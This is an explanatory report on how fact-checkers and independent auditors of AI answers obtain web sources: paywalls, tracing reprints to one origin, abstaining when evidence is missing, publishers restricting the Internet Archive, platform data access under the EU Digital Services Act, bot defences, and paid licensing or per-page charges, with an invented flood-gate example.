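| Licensed databases | Titles under contract | Often the same day; some titles hold articles back | Contracts that forbid automated use |
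| A person with a subscription | Whatever that person pays for | Minutes to a day | Most readers can't repeat the check |

Wikimedia offers both bulk downloads and an interface, which complement each other. A program that checks thousands of claims can download Wikipedia's text once and search its own copy, so its searches put no load on the live site. For a recent event, it can use the interface to fetch the current version of one article. Each version has a permanent number, so the checker can record exactly which text it read. Wikipedia is most useful for its footnotes, which may lead to an open primary source.

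Many fact-checking organisations add a block of data called ClaimReview to their articles. It lists the claim, who made it, the organisation's rating and a link to the full article, so a program can search for earlier checks without interpreting the prose. Google has offered a free search tool for these records. A match saves work only if the wording, date and place fit the new claim. The checker should still open the article and follow its sources, because the rating is another organisation's conclusion.

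A subscription's terms may allow reading an article but forbid pasting it into an AI system. The subscriber can instead write a short note of what the article establishes. Web archives can supply copies of articles, though many publishers now block these archives.

### Several pages, one source

When a news report cannot be opened, the most tempting substitute is an open page that repeats it. A full, authorised reprint is a good way to read the report, but it is a mistake to count reprints as extra confirmation. Journalists count a report and its reprints as one source, and medicine has a similar rule. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, tells reviewers to link all the reports of one study.

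*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 were near-copies of another outlet's article. The true share is higher, because the sample left out many of the matching articles and the method missed reworded ones. Of 150 matched pairs sorted by hand with an AI assistant's help, 52 came from news agencies, 40 from newspapers with the same owner and 22 from syndication. Another 27 were false matches, mostly caused by shared boilerplate such as login pages.

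Some language models treat each copy of a report as new evidence. When researchers gave models false claims about invented people, Microsoft's phi4 accepted 21% of them after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less easily swayed. But when it was told in a note that all the reports were reprints of one story, it rejected every claim, including the true ones. That is also a mistake, because a single source can be right.

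To trace reports to their origin, the checker puts them in order of publication and checks each one for a credit, such as an agency's name or a link to another outlet. It follows the credits back to somebody who saw the event, holds the document or made the measurement. If a report has no credit, shared quotations and identical mistakes are the best clues to where it came from.

Metales and colleagues also tested a simple score for uncredited copies. Let *E*(*o*) be the set of names, dates, figures and quotations in the earlier report, and *E*(*r*) the same for the later one. The novelty of the later report is the share of its items that the earlier one lacks:

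*N* = |*E*(*r*) \ *E*(*o*)| ÷ |*E*(*r*)|

Treating a score below 0.4 as a sign of copying caught 91% of articles that phi4 had reworded and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. It caught only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add details of their own. A low score is therefore good evidence of copying, but a high score is weak evidence of independence.

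The checker should then show the judging model only one report from each origin. In a test with false claims inserted into real news articles, this cut the share of copied falsehoods that phi4 accepted from more than half to 9%. It also reduced the share of true claims phi4 accepted by 2.4 percentage points.

Explicitly stating the conclusion about the sources' origins also helps. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) gave twelve models sets of pages in which every page traced back to the same weak source, such as an anonymous forum post. Seven models called the claim established in 29% to 96% of cases, and the other five, including GPT-5.5 and three Claude models, did so in 5% or fewer. When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly about the sources, it judged 97 of 100 cases correctly. But when the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of 100 answers still called the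 claim established. Attaching GPT-4o's own label to the summary reduced that number to three.

### When to abstain

A checker should abstain on part of a claim if nobody has read a source that could settle it, or if people have read only summaries of a report and nobody has read the report itself. If one source cannot be opened but another settles the point, the checker need not abstain.

The checker should apply this rule from the log, because models are bad at detecting when their evidence is insufficient. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested three small models that were told to abstain when they had no evidence. The models answered at most 3% of questions when the evidence was missing, but between 13.6% and 74.3% when a fluent passage supported a wrong answer.

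Partial evidence can also lead a model to answer questions it would otherwise decline. In *CLADE* (2026), the model Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 83.8% of questions when the page had no information about the answer, but on only 55.3% when the page gave just the answer's general category. Many of the extra answers were wrong. The opening lines of a paywalled article often provide only this kind of partial evidence, so they should be left out of the evidence packet.

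When a page is missing, telling the model so works better than giving it other passages. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) removed the passages that answered 557 questions from a copy of Wikipedia and let several models search what was left. An ordinary search tool still returned the nearest passages. When the tool instead returned a message that no reliable results were found, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models abstained on an average of 84% of the questions, up from 24%. Putting a warning above the irrelevant passages barely helped.

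The message had little effect on two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which abstained on about 3% of the questions. They answered from memory, and were right on 39% and wrong or evasive on about 43%. An instruction at the start of the session had more effect, but raised their abstention rate only to 17%.

A model's memory can be accurate, especially on old claims. In one of Usmanova and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.8 judged 81% of 63 real-world claims correctly without being given any evidence. But readers can't check a model's memory, and it doesn't help with last week's news. A verdict without a source should be labeled as unsourced.

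### A worked example

Suppose that somebody claims on 8 March that "Norvale council paid £2.4 million for a flood gate that has never passed a safety test." The town, the gate and all the sources are invented. The claim has two parts, the payment and the test record. A spending record would settle the first, and a test certificate or a report by somebody who has seen one would settle the second. The search produces this log:

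| Source | Outcome | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Council spending records | Read and relevant | Payment of £2.4 million on 14 February |
| Council minutes | Read and silent | A second test took place in January; no result given |
| *Norvale Courier* investigation | Found but not read (paywall after two sentences) | Nothing yet |
| Manufacturer's test page | Found but not read (code 403) | Nothing |
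| Regional news site | Read and relevant | The gate failed a test in November; credits the *Courier* |
| News aggregator | Read and relevant | Reprint of the regional site's article |
| Local blog | Read and relevant | The same failure; no credit |

The payment part of the claim is settled. For the test record, three open pages report a failure and none reports a pass, but all three appear to go back to one *Courier* report that the checker hasn't read. The regional site credits the *Courier*, and the aggregator reprints the regional site. The blog appeared a day later, and eight of its ten names, dates, figures and quotations are in the regional site's article. Its novelty is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2, so it is probably a copy as well. A system that counted the three pages as independent sources would return "supported".

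If nobody can get access, the verdict on the whole claim is "not enough information", and the reader should see why:

> Our verdict is "not enough information", which does not mean that no evidence exists. Council records confirm the payment. A *Norvale Courier* investigation may settle whether the gate has passed a test, but it is behind a paywall and we have not read it. The free articles we found all appear to repeat that investigation.

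Here a colleague subscribes to the *Courier* and reads the whole article. Near the end, it reports that the gate passed its second test on 20 January, according to a certificate that the reporter had seen. The open pages had left this out. The claim is false, and the disclosure changes:

> The claim is refuted. The council did pay £2.4 million for the gate, according to its spending records. But the gate passed a safety test on 20 January, after failing one in November. The January result comes from a single source, a *Norvale Courier* investigation that only subscribers can read. A member of our staff read it in full on 9 March. Council minutes confirm that a second test took place but do not give the result. Three free articles mention only the November failure, and all three appear to be based on the *Courier*'s report. The manufacturer's website blocked our request for its test page.

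## Getting web data as an independent auditor

Independent auditors examine AI systems or platforms without working for the companies that run them. They face the same barriers as fact-checkers, but they often judge hundreds of answers at once and may need a page months after an AI product cited it.

A cited page may change before an auditor checks it. Suppose an assistant reports on Monday that a fire killed 12 people and cites a newspaper, which raises the figure to 15 on Tuesday. An auditor who opens the link on Friday will record an error that the assistant didn't make. To grade the answer fairly, the auditor needs a copy of the page as it stood on Monday.

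Auditors studying what a model could have read in training need a sample of the web. The usual choice, Common Crawl, leaves out sites that block its crawler. To trace how a false claim spread before a chatbot repeated it, auditors need posts and view counts, which the social platforms control.

### Publishers that limit the Internet Archive

The Internet Archive, an American nonprofit library, has saved copies of web pages since 1996. Its Wayback Machine lets anyone look up a page by address and date, so it is the obvious place to find Monday's version of the article.

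In January 2026, Nieman Lab, a Harvard University publication about journalism, reported that several large publishers were restricting the Archive. Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) names *The Guardian*, *The New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and many papers of USA Today Co. (formerly Gannett), the largest American newspaper company.

The publishers restricted the Archive in different ways, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*, which quotes the January report at length. The *Times* blocks the Archive's crawlers at its servers, and in late 2025 it also disallowed one of them, archive.org_bot, in robots.txt. *The Guardian* removed itself from the Archive's APIs and had its article pages filtered out of the Wayback Machine's address search, though its home pages and topic pages still appear. USA Today Co. added two crawler names to its papers'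 robots.txt files in 2025. For the *Des Moines Register*, one of those papers, the Wayback Machine now returns only a notice that the address has been excluded.

WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) reports that *The Guardian* does not block the Internet Archive's crawler, so a survey of robots.txt files would miss the newspaper. The Archive may hold copies of the newspaper's articles that an auditor can't look up.

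### What the two Nieman Lab counts measured

For the January report, Nieman Lab used the journalist Ben Welsh's database of robots.txt files from 1,167 news sites. The Archive had not confirmed which crawlers it ran, so the reporters searched for four crawler names that the tracking service Dark Visitors associated with it. In nine countries, 241 sites disallowed at least one of the four.

That is 21% of the list, but it mostly reflects one company's decision. USA Today Co. owned 87% of the 241 sites that refused the Archive, or about 210. It also owned 18% of the sites on Welsh's whole list, which is again about 210, so practically all of its papers on the list had refused. Only about 31 of the other 957 sites (3%) had done so.

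Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*, repeated the count in May and found 141 more sites, for a total of 382 in ten countries. Of these, 342 were local, and 93% of the full sample was in the United States. Many belonged to five large American chains, including McClatchy and Tribune Publishing as well as USA Today Co. (The May article puts USA Today Co.'s share of the January sites at about 80%, but the 87% figure fits the make-up of Welsh's list better.)

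In May the reporters also searched for Heritrix, another of the Archive's crawlers, under several versions of its name, and checked some sites outside Welsh's list by hand. Some of the 141 sites added to the count may therefore already have refused the Archive in January, so the rise from 241 to 382 isn't a growth rate. The count also doesn't give the share of American local news that the Archive is losing, because there is no known total for the hand-checked sites.

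It can also be hard to tell which crawler a name belongs to. Mark Graham, the director of the Wayback Machine, told Nieman Lab that it does not use three names that publishers and journalists often attribute to it. Deck and Tameez kept one of them, ia_archiver-web.archive.org, on Nieman Lab's list because publishers disallow it in the belief that it belongs to the Archive. This makes sense for counting publishers who want to keep the Archive out, but a rule against that name alone would not stop the Archive from saving their pages.

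WIRED's figure of 23 major news sites has the same problem, because it counts sites that block ia_archiverbot, another name Graham disowned. Fortune (2026) then merged the two counts by describing the 23 as part of the 241. To find out whether the Archive is still saving a newspaper, an auditor should look up a few of the paper's recent articles in the Wayback Machine instead of using these lists.

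### The publishers' reasons and the Archive's reply

The publishers fear that AI companies will use the Archive to get content they can no longer take from the publishers' own sites. *The Guardian* acted after its access logs showed that the Archive often crawled its site. A *Times* spokesperson told Nieman Lab that the Wayback Machine gives "unfettered access to Times content", including to AI companies. Some publishers also worry about the public using the Archive, according to Macquarie University's *News sites are locking out the Internet Archive to stop AI crawling*.

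There is little evidence that AI companies use the Internet Archive to get around publishers' refusals. *The Guardian* had documented no case in January, and by May no news publisher had confirmed one to Nieman Lab. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* mentions a 2023 analysis that found material from the Archive in AI training sets. This gives the fear some basis, but it doesn't show that anyone used the Archive to get around a refusal. Few publishers refused AI crawlers before August 2023, and a page that reached a training set through the Archive at that time was probably available from its original site too.

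Graham replied in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026) that the concerns are "understandable, but unfounded". He wrote that the Archive limits request rates, filters and monitors traffic, and responds to new scraping patterns. He later told Nieman Lab that the Archive's terms allow people to use its collections only for scholarship and research. He gives no figures for how much automated copying the controls stop. EFF, an American digital-rights group, argues that publishers should leave nonprofit archives out of their dispute with AI companies, however the courts decide it.

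The Archive's controls can also hinder auditors. An anonymous reader of Techdirt's first article complained of being blocked for up to two hours after opening a handful of archived pages. This is only one anecdote, but an auditor looking up 400 old pages is more likely to hit such a limit than an ordinary reader.

The publishers' position had changed little by early summer, though more than 200 journalists had signed a petition supporting the Wayback Machine. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* reports that the Internet Archive had also joined two American journalism organisations, the Poynter Institute and Investigative Reporters and Editors, in a plan to train 300 newsrooms by the end of 2027 to preserve their own work. This would help future historians more than auditors, since a newspaper that keeps its own archive can still refuse to open it. It can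 also change an article without leaving an outside copy to compare it with.

### What audits lose without the Archive

Sites that spread false claims often disappear quickly, and the Archive may hold the only copies. Dahlke, Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 study that began with a list of 758 disinformation sites. Of these, 575 (76%) were already offline, and the researchers had to reconstruct them from archived snapshots.

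Audits of web access also depend on the Archive. Steinacker-Olsztyn et al. and Longpre et al. both relied on its old copies of robots.txt files. If a newspaper asks to be excluded from the Wayback Machine, the old versions of its robots.txt file may disappear from public view along with its articles, and nobody can then check when it began to refuse AI crawlers.

Welsh's project fills part of this gap. Since March 2022 it has saved screenshots, robots.txt files and lists of links from the home pages of more than 1,100 news sites in 32 countries and offers them in bulk, according to beSpacific's *News homepages, archived*. But it covers only home pages, and it stores the screenshots on the Internet Archive.

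### Platform data since 2023

Meta's CrowdTangle tool let researchers and newsrooms follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram and see how widely people shared them. Meta closed it on 14 August 2024. Academics and nonprofit researchers can apply to use its replacement, the Meta Content Library, but most newsrooms don't qualify.

In 2023, X ended the free API access that many academics relied on. Since September of that year, its terms have forbidden scraping without written permission. In November 2024, X added a charge of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who views more than a million posts in a day in breach of the terms.

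In May 2023, Reddit cut off Pushshift, an archive of its posts that researchers used heavily, and that July it began charging for large-scale API use. It still offers free access for approved noncommercial research. In 2025, it stopped the Wayback Machine from saving its discussions because it feared that AI companies would use the saved copies to get posts that Reddit sells.

Data from an official API can also have gaps. APIs often return records in the order they were created, so when a request limit cuts a collection short, the missing posts tend to come from the same period (*Web Scraping for Research*, 2024). An auditor who hits the limit while a rumour is spreading fastest may miss the posts from those hours and conclude that it spread slowly.

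Results can also depend on where the auditor is. Hölzl, Keusch and Collins (2025), in *Where You Are Is What You Get?*, sent identical queries to Google Trends, YouTube and a news database from Austria, Germany, the United States and Australia, and received inconsistent samples. They advise researchers to draw several samples where they can and to report where they downloaded each one.

### Article 40 of the EU Digital Services Act

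Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some of this data. It applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, public health or fundamental rights.

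A researcher applies directly to the company for data that is already public, such as posts and their reaction counts. The applicant can work for a nonprofit instead of a university, but must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the research, protect the data and request only what the project needs.

Data that the public can't see, such as records of what a platform recommended to its users, requires a longer procedure:

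1. The researcher, who must belong to a research organisation, applies to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The application has to explain which data the project needs and why, and the researcher must promise to publish the results free of charge.
2. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision. For many of the largest platforms, that country is Ireland. A researcher elsewhere can apply through the coordinator at home, who makes a first assessment and passes the application on.
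3. If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a formal request for the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, and only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator has another 15 days to decide.
4. The platform provides the data under conditions that the coordinator sets, for example in a secure system that the researcher can't copy files from.

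This procedure opened on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. The rules give the coordinator 80 working days to decide on an application, so even someone who applied on the first day could have waited until late February 2026 for an answer.

The Commission has described obstacles to early requests for public data. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made applying too burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, including its failure to give researchers proper access to public data. The Commission objected in particular that X's terms forbid eligible researchers from scraping public posts.

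Article 40 is of limited use for auditing AI answers. Google Search is a designated service, so an auditor could try to use the law to study AI Overviews. The law covers a separate chatbot only if the Commission designates that chatbot or a service it belongs to. It also gives researchers no right to a newspaper's articles, so an auditor can't use it to get a page that a publisher has removed from the Wayback Machine.

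### How bot defences catch research crawlers

Auditors who collect pages themselves face the defences that site owners set up against scrapers. *Quantifying the Systematic Bias in the Accessibility and Inaccessibility of Web Scraping* (Dahlke, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) provides the best measurement of what such a collection misses. The researchers took 106,685 addresses of hard-news articles and misinformation pages from the browsing records of 1,238 American adults in the months around the 2020 election. A year later, they tried to open each one with an automated Chrome browser.

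The results fall into four categories, including errors and restricted pages. An error is a server response with a status code of 400 or above. A restricted page loads but shows a paywall, a login form or a notice instead of the content. A trained classifier detected restricted pages from their text.

| Result | Hard news | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Full content | 91.1% | 95.9% |
| Restricted | 0.7% | 0.4% |
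| Error | 8.1% | 2.8% |
| Browser crashed | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Only 91.3% of the pages in Dahlke and colleagues' study had anything a researcher could read. They classify 99.9% as "accessible" because they count every page unless the browser crashed.

For a study of the news as a whole, the bias is small. If people had visited 1,000 news pages and 100 misinformation pages, the browser would have recovered 911 of the news pages and about 96 of the misinformation pages, and the share of misinformation would have risen from 9.1% to 9.5%. The bias is much larger for some individual outlets. More than 75% of the requests to *The New York Times* returned an error. Newspapers rarely delete that many of their articles within a year, so the server was probably refusing an automated browser. Dahlke and colleagues didn't test this, and their error category combines refusals with pages that no longer existed.

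One outlet can also distort a comparison between groups of outlets. Liberal news pages returned errors 9.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for conservative ones. The study counts the *Times* as liberal, so the *Times*'s refusals may account for much of that difference. A comparison of liberal and conservative reporting based on this collection would have included few *Times* articles.

The researchers repeated the requests after 18 months and again after two years, when the share of news pages behind a paywall or similar barrier had risen from 0.7% to 2.9%. All three rounds took place before August 2023, when publishers began refusing AI crawlers in large numbers. A collection made today would probably miss more pages, especially from reputable outlets. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* found that websites now refuse even a research bot that identifies itself honestly more often than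 an ordinary browser.

Refusals are only one source of error. *Should we trust web-scraped data?* (Foerderer, 2023) lists three others: pages change, sites show different visitors different content, and no complete list of the web exists to draw a sample from. An auditor can reduce the effect of changing pages by collecting them early. The lack of a complete list is harder to deal with, because a log records no error for a page the auditor never knew about.

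### Identifying the crawler and asking for access

An auditor should give the crawler its own name, with a link to a page that explains the project and gives a contact address. The crawler in Lawenda's survey of 3.4 million sites is a good model. It used one fixed name, followed robots.txt, waited up to ten seconds between requests when a site asked for a delay, and never logged in. Even with a ten-second delay, a crawler can fetch 8,640 pages a day from a single site, more than most audits need.

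Dahlke and colleagues recommend using a real browser because many pages load their text with scripts. The browser can still identify itself by the project's name. Pretending to be an ordinary reader would get the auditor past some blocks, but the site's owner could fairly object, and the audit would no longer show what an honest researcher can reach.

A short test run will show which sites block the crawler. The auditor can then ask the most important ones to add it to their allowlists. Newspaper chains are worth asking first because one owner could grant access to many sites. USA Today Co., for example, closed about 210 sites to the Archive with a single decision. Some owners do agree, including a site operator who commented on Techdirt's first article that he had made arrangements for certain academics so that his defences against AI crawlers would not hinder their work.

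The auditor should record the date of every such agreement. If a newspaper gives the crawler access during the audit, the results for that newspaper before and after that date aren't comparable.

### Saving what the product cited

The auditor should save each cited page as soon as the AI product gives its answer, along with the answer, the time, the location and the server's response. A screenshot helps when the page's layout matters, for example to show that the page carried a "satire" label. Where the publisher allows it, the auditor can also ask the Wayback Machine to save the page, which gives readers an independent copy.

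Even if an auditor saves a cited page as soon as the AI product answers, the copy may differ from the text the product used. That text may have come from an index that is weeks old, or from a page that the publisher sends only to licensed partners. The auditor can't settle this by imitating the company's fetcher, because many servers check the network address a request comes from. The audit should therefore describe the saved page as what a reader who followed the link would have found.

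Copyright usually prevents an auditor from publishing hundreds of full articles. Lawenda released the fields extracted from each site and withheld other people's text. An auditor can also publish a hash, a short string computed from a file's contents, for each saved page. Anyone with a copy of the file can then check whether it is identical to the auditor's.

### Estimating and reporting the gap

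To estimate what a crawl missed, an auditor needs a list of pages or sites that is independent of the crawler. In an audit of citations, that list is the set of addresses cited in the AI answers. A sample of the web is harder to check. Lawenda used Slovakia's public registry of domains, and Foerderer compared several scrapes of an online games marketplace with the owner's records. Without such outside information, researchers generally can't determine how much of a source they have covered, according to *PRITES* (2025), a framework for assessing scraped data. They can still state their assumptions about the missing part.

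Dahlke and colleagues propose that every study report its four outcomes separately for each type of site and test whether the types differ. A hypothetical audit illustrates the proposal and why the test isn't enough. An auditor samples 400 pages that an assistant cited, half of them from newspapers, and checks whether each page supports the answer.

| Cited pages | Sampled | Read in full | Did not support the answer |
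|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 200 | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Other sites | 200 | 180 | 46 (26%) |
| All | 400 | 280 | 56 (20%) |

The recommended test, called chi-squared, compares these counts with what the auditor would expect if both types were equally easy to read. In that case each would have 140 pages read and 60 unread. Each of the four counts is off by 40, so the statistic is

(40² ÷ 140) + (40² ÷ 60) + (40² ÷ 140) + (40² ÷ 60) = 76.2

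A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, so newspaper pages were clearly harder to access. But the test assumes that pages are independent, and one newspaper's server may have refused forty of them at once. The auditor should therefore also report how many sites the inaccessible pages came from.

A significant result doesn't show how far off the 20% figure is. If all 120 unread pages supported the answers, the true rate would be 56 ÷ 400, or 14%. If none did, it would be 176 ÷ 400, or 44%. This range assumes nothing about the unread pages, but it is too wide to be much use.

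The auditor could narrow it by assuming that unread newspaper pages are like the ones the crawler read. Newspapers supplied half the citations, so the estimate becomes

(0.5 × 10%) + (0.5 × 25.6%) = 17.8%

But the assumption is doubtful, because the paywalls that blocked the auditor may also have blocked the assistant. If the assistant cited articles after reading only their headlines, the unread pages would contain more failures.

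It is better to check. The auditor picks 30 of the 100 unread newspaper pages at random, and a colleague with subscriptions reads them. (Dahlke and colleagues suggest recovering missing pages from an online archive, which is no longer possible for some of these newspapers.) Suppose that 12 of the 30, or 40%, don't support the answer. That implies about 40 failures among the 100 unread newspaper pages. Assuming that the 20 unread pages from other sites fail at the same rate as the rest of their group adds about 5, and the estimate is

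(10 + 40 + 46 + 5) ÷ 400 = 25%

Because the follow-up sample was small, the 95% range is roughly 21% to 30%. Thirty articles were enough to show that the first adjustment had moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

The auditor should publish the 25% and its range with the facts behind them: the crawler could not read 120 of the 400 pages, 100 of those came from newspapers, and a colleague read 30 of them through subscriptions. Anyone who doubts the assumption about the 20 pages that did not come from newspapers can then recalculate the result.

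## Paying for access through licences and per-page charges

An auditor who asks a site owner for access depends on the owner's goodwill, and the alternative is to pay. Large AI companies already buy access from large publishers, and several technology firms are building systems that would let any program pay for a single page. These arrangements provide different things, and some would not help a fact-checker.

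### What a licence covers

FT Strategies found that announced deals usually define rights by use and seldom by crawler name. A right to train lets a company use a body of text to build a model. A right to retrieve lets it look up an article when somebody asks a question, and a right to display lets it show a summary, quotation or link in the answer. The parties may also count each use differently. A training deal can cover a fixed dataset, while the parties to a retrieval deal can count the answers that draw on the publisher's articles.

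A licence to train on a newspaper's archive doesn't let a program open this week's articles, so a fact-checker needs the rights to retrieve and quote them.

Most of the known money is in bilateral licences, which one publisher negotiates with one AI company. FT Strategies collected 48 publicly known relationships between publishers and technology companies, 30 of them involving AI or AI search. Nearly all the terms are confidential. Press reports put News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI at more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits, and *The New York Times*'s 2025 agreement with Amazon at $20 million to $25 million a year. Such deals are out of reach for a village newspaper, and Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) calls one-off deals "an insurmountable challenge if you don't have scale and leverage".

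In a collective licence, many rights holders appoint one body to negotiate and collect payment for them, as songwriters do. A marketplace instead handles payments between many sellers and many buyers. Two small experiments of this kind began on Cloudflare's network in July 2026, according to PPC Land. The search company Ceramic.ai pays publishers that opt in whenever their content appears in its results. You.com lets an AI agent buy a single piece of premium content when it needs it. Neither company disclosed its prices.

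Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's paid data service, charges for a fast, reliable feed of Wikipedia's text in a convenient format. The text itself is free for anyone to reuse with credit. Google became the first paying customer in 2022. In January 2026 the Foundation also named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on that list. The service brought in about $8 million in the year to June 2025, a few per cent of the Foundation's income. It has a free tier for light use, and the Internet Archive has had free access since the service's early days.

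### A per-page charge, step by step

Cloudflare launched Pay Per Crawl in July 2025. A site owner can let each crawler in free, block it or charge it. The charge relies on status code 402, "Payment Required", which had existed for decades with hardly any use. Suppose that the *Norvale Courier*, the invented newspaper from the flood-gate example, charges one cent a page. As Cloudflare's launch announcement and Cloudflare's *Crawl pages* explain, a purchase goes like this:

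1. The crawler's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, publishes one of them and asks Cloudflare to verify the crawler. It also sets up a payment account.
2. The crawler requests an article and signs the request with its private key, so that nobody else can run up a bill in its name.
3. Cloudflare's server withholds the article and replies with code 402 and the price, $0.01.
4. The crawler repeats the request with a line agreeing to pay exactly $0.01. Its signature must cover that line too, which prevents anyone from altering the price on the way.
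5. Cloudflare checks the signature and the price, then delivers the article with code 200 and a note of the amount charged.
6. Cloudflare adds up the charges, bills the operator and pays the *Courier* monthly, provided that its balance has reached a minimum.

A crawler can avoid the extra round trip by stating in its first request the most it will pay. If the price is one cent, a crawler with a two-cent limit pays one cent, and one with a half-cent limit gets the 402 reply instead of the article. Since December 2025, verified crawlers have also been able to download a list of the sites that charge them, according to Cloudflare's *Pay Per Crawl (Private beta)* (2025).

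Several details of Cloudflare's scheme matter to a small buyer. Its *Pay Per Crawl FAQ* says that every repeat visit to a page is charged. It also says that an owner can set only one price for all the crawlers it charges, so the *Courier* could let a research crawler in free but couldn't simply give it a discount. An owner who can program may vary the price from page to page. The site's other defences apply before the charge, so if the *Courier* leaves "Block AI bots" switched on, even a crawler that would pay is blocked before it is quoted a price.

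The payment covers delivery of the page. Cloudflare's launch announcement left open how to attach separate licences for training, search and other uses, so a fact-checking group would still have to check the site's terms before quoting an article at length.

### Little evidence that crawlers pay

Cloudflare's documentation, *AI Crawl Control*, still described Pay Per Crawl as a closed beta in November 2026. Its comparison of plans lists the option to charge crawlers only for enterprise customers with Cloudflare's bot-management product, although others can ask to join the beta. Publishers can't see their accumulated earnings on their control panel and have to ask Cloudflare for the balance. Cloudflare hasn't published the total revenue or the number of crawlers that pay.

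Cloudflare says that sites on its network send bots more than a billion 402 replies a day, but that these "too often go unheard". Each reply is a request for payment, so the figure doesn't show how many bots pay. Some replies may come from site owners who don't expect to be paid, because charging a crawler that has no payment account has the same effect as blocking it.

PPC Land reports that Cloudflare now considers a crawl a poor measure of value, since an AI product may fetch a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never cite it. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) announced a beta on 30 September in which AI companies report when they use publishers' content, and Cloudflare bills them and pays the publishers. Publishers' income therefore depends on the AI companies' own counts. A publisher could compare those counts with the citations it finds in answers,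 but this would miss any answers that a page influenced without being cited.

Another Cloudflare product could suit small buyers better. Lohe, Ridgely and Papper (2026), in *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*, describe a charge that any program can pay without opening an account with the seller. The buyer pays in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar, and attaches proof of payment when it repeats its request. A fact-checking group could therefore buy an article without first getting Cloudflare to verify its crawler, unless the seller insists on knowing who is buying. But the closed beta that opened in September takes only sellers based in the United States. Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) names no newspapers among the first users, which are Cloudflare's own AI Gateway, Ceramic.ai and Stocktwits, a social network for investors.

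InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon offers all customers of its delivery network a similar way to charge for access. The article adds that anonymous payments are a problem for European sellers, who may need to know the buyer's country to calculate VAT.

### Really Simple Licensing and terms.txt

Both proposals would let a site publish its terms in a file that any crawler can read, whichever company delivers the site's pages.

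The Really Simple Licensing (RSL) standard reached version 1.0 in December 2025. A site owner writes the licence terms in a structured file and links to it from robots.txt. The terms can differ for search, training and AI answers. The owner can allow free use, require credit, or charge a fee per crawl or per use. Owners who want a collective licence can join the RSL Collective, a nonprofit that negotiates for its members as a group. Reddit, Yahoo and Medium were among the early supporters, but no large AI company had publicly agreed to pay under the standard when version 1.0 came out. The Collective has published no royalty figures.

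Like robots.txt, an RSL file relies on a server or delivery network to refuse unlicensed requests. Cloudflare's documentation explains how a site owner can include a link to the licence in each refusal, so that the operator of a blocked crawler can at least find the site's terms.

Chowdhury's terms.txt proposal goes further by having the site's own server enforce the terms, without Cloudflare. In the sample file, which uses illustrative prices, search crawlers and live agents may read ordinary articles free, archives may keep them in full, and training crawlers pay $0.002 a request. For premium articles, live agents pay $0.01 and training crawlers may not use them. The crawler signs a statement of its purpose, and the server applies the matching rule and sends a signed receipt with each page. If a dispute arises, both sides have a record of what the site delivered and on what terms.

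Chowdhury acknowledges that a signature proves who stated a purpose but not that the statement was true. A company could say "search" and train on the page anyway. The sample file also lets unsigned programs read ordinary articles, so a training crawler could avoid the fee more easily by not signing. A site could require signatures everywhere, but that would shut out any archive or researcher whose software can't sign.

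Chowdhury's prototype added 0.65 milliseconds to a paid request in tests on one machine, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Persuading AI companies to sign their requests and pay is harder. Chowdhury suggests a large publisher could test this within a year, and would count it as evidence against the idea if crawlers didn't change their behaviour on sites that publish terms.

### A small fact-checker's monthly bill

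Suppose a fact-checking group examines 1,000 claims a month and opens 30 pages for each, or 30,000 pages in total. The table gives the cost if every page costs the same.

| Price per page | Where the price comes from | Per claim | Per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.001 | The minimum in Pay Per Crawl | $0.03 | $30 | $360 |
| $0.01 | An example in Cloudflare's documentation | $0.30 | $300 | $3,600 |
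| $0.10 | Invented for this calculation | $3.00 | $3,000 | $36,000 |

No newspaper is known to charge any of these prices. Almost any group could pay the lowest, but the highest would mean a bill as large as a modest salary.

Most pages on the web are free, so the group would rarely pay for all 30. If *n* is the number of claims, *k* the pages opened for each, *s* the share of those pages that charge and *p* the price, the monthly cost is

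*n* × *k* × *s* × *p*

With an invented share of 20%, the three monthly bills fall to $6, $60 and $600. The group can save more by reading the free pages first and buying an article only if it might settle the claim. One purchase per claim would cost $1, $10 or $100 a month. Keeping a copy of each purchased article, where the terms allow, also saves money because the group must pay again each time it reopens one.

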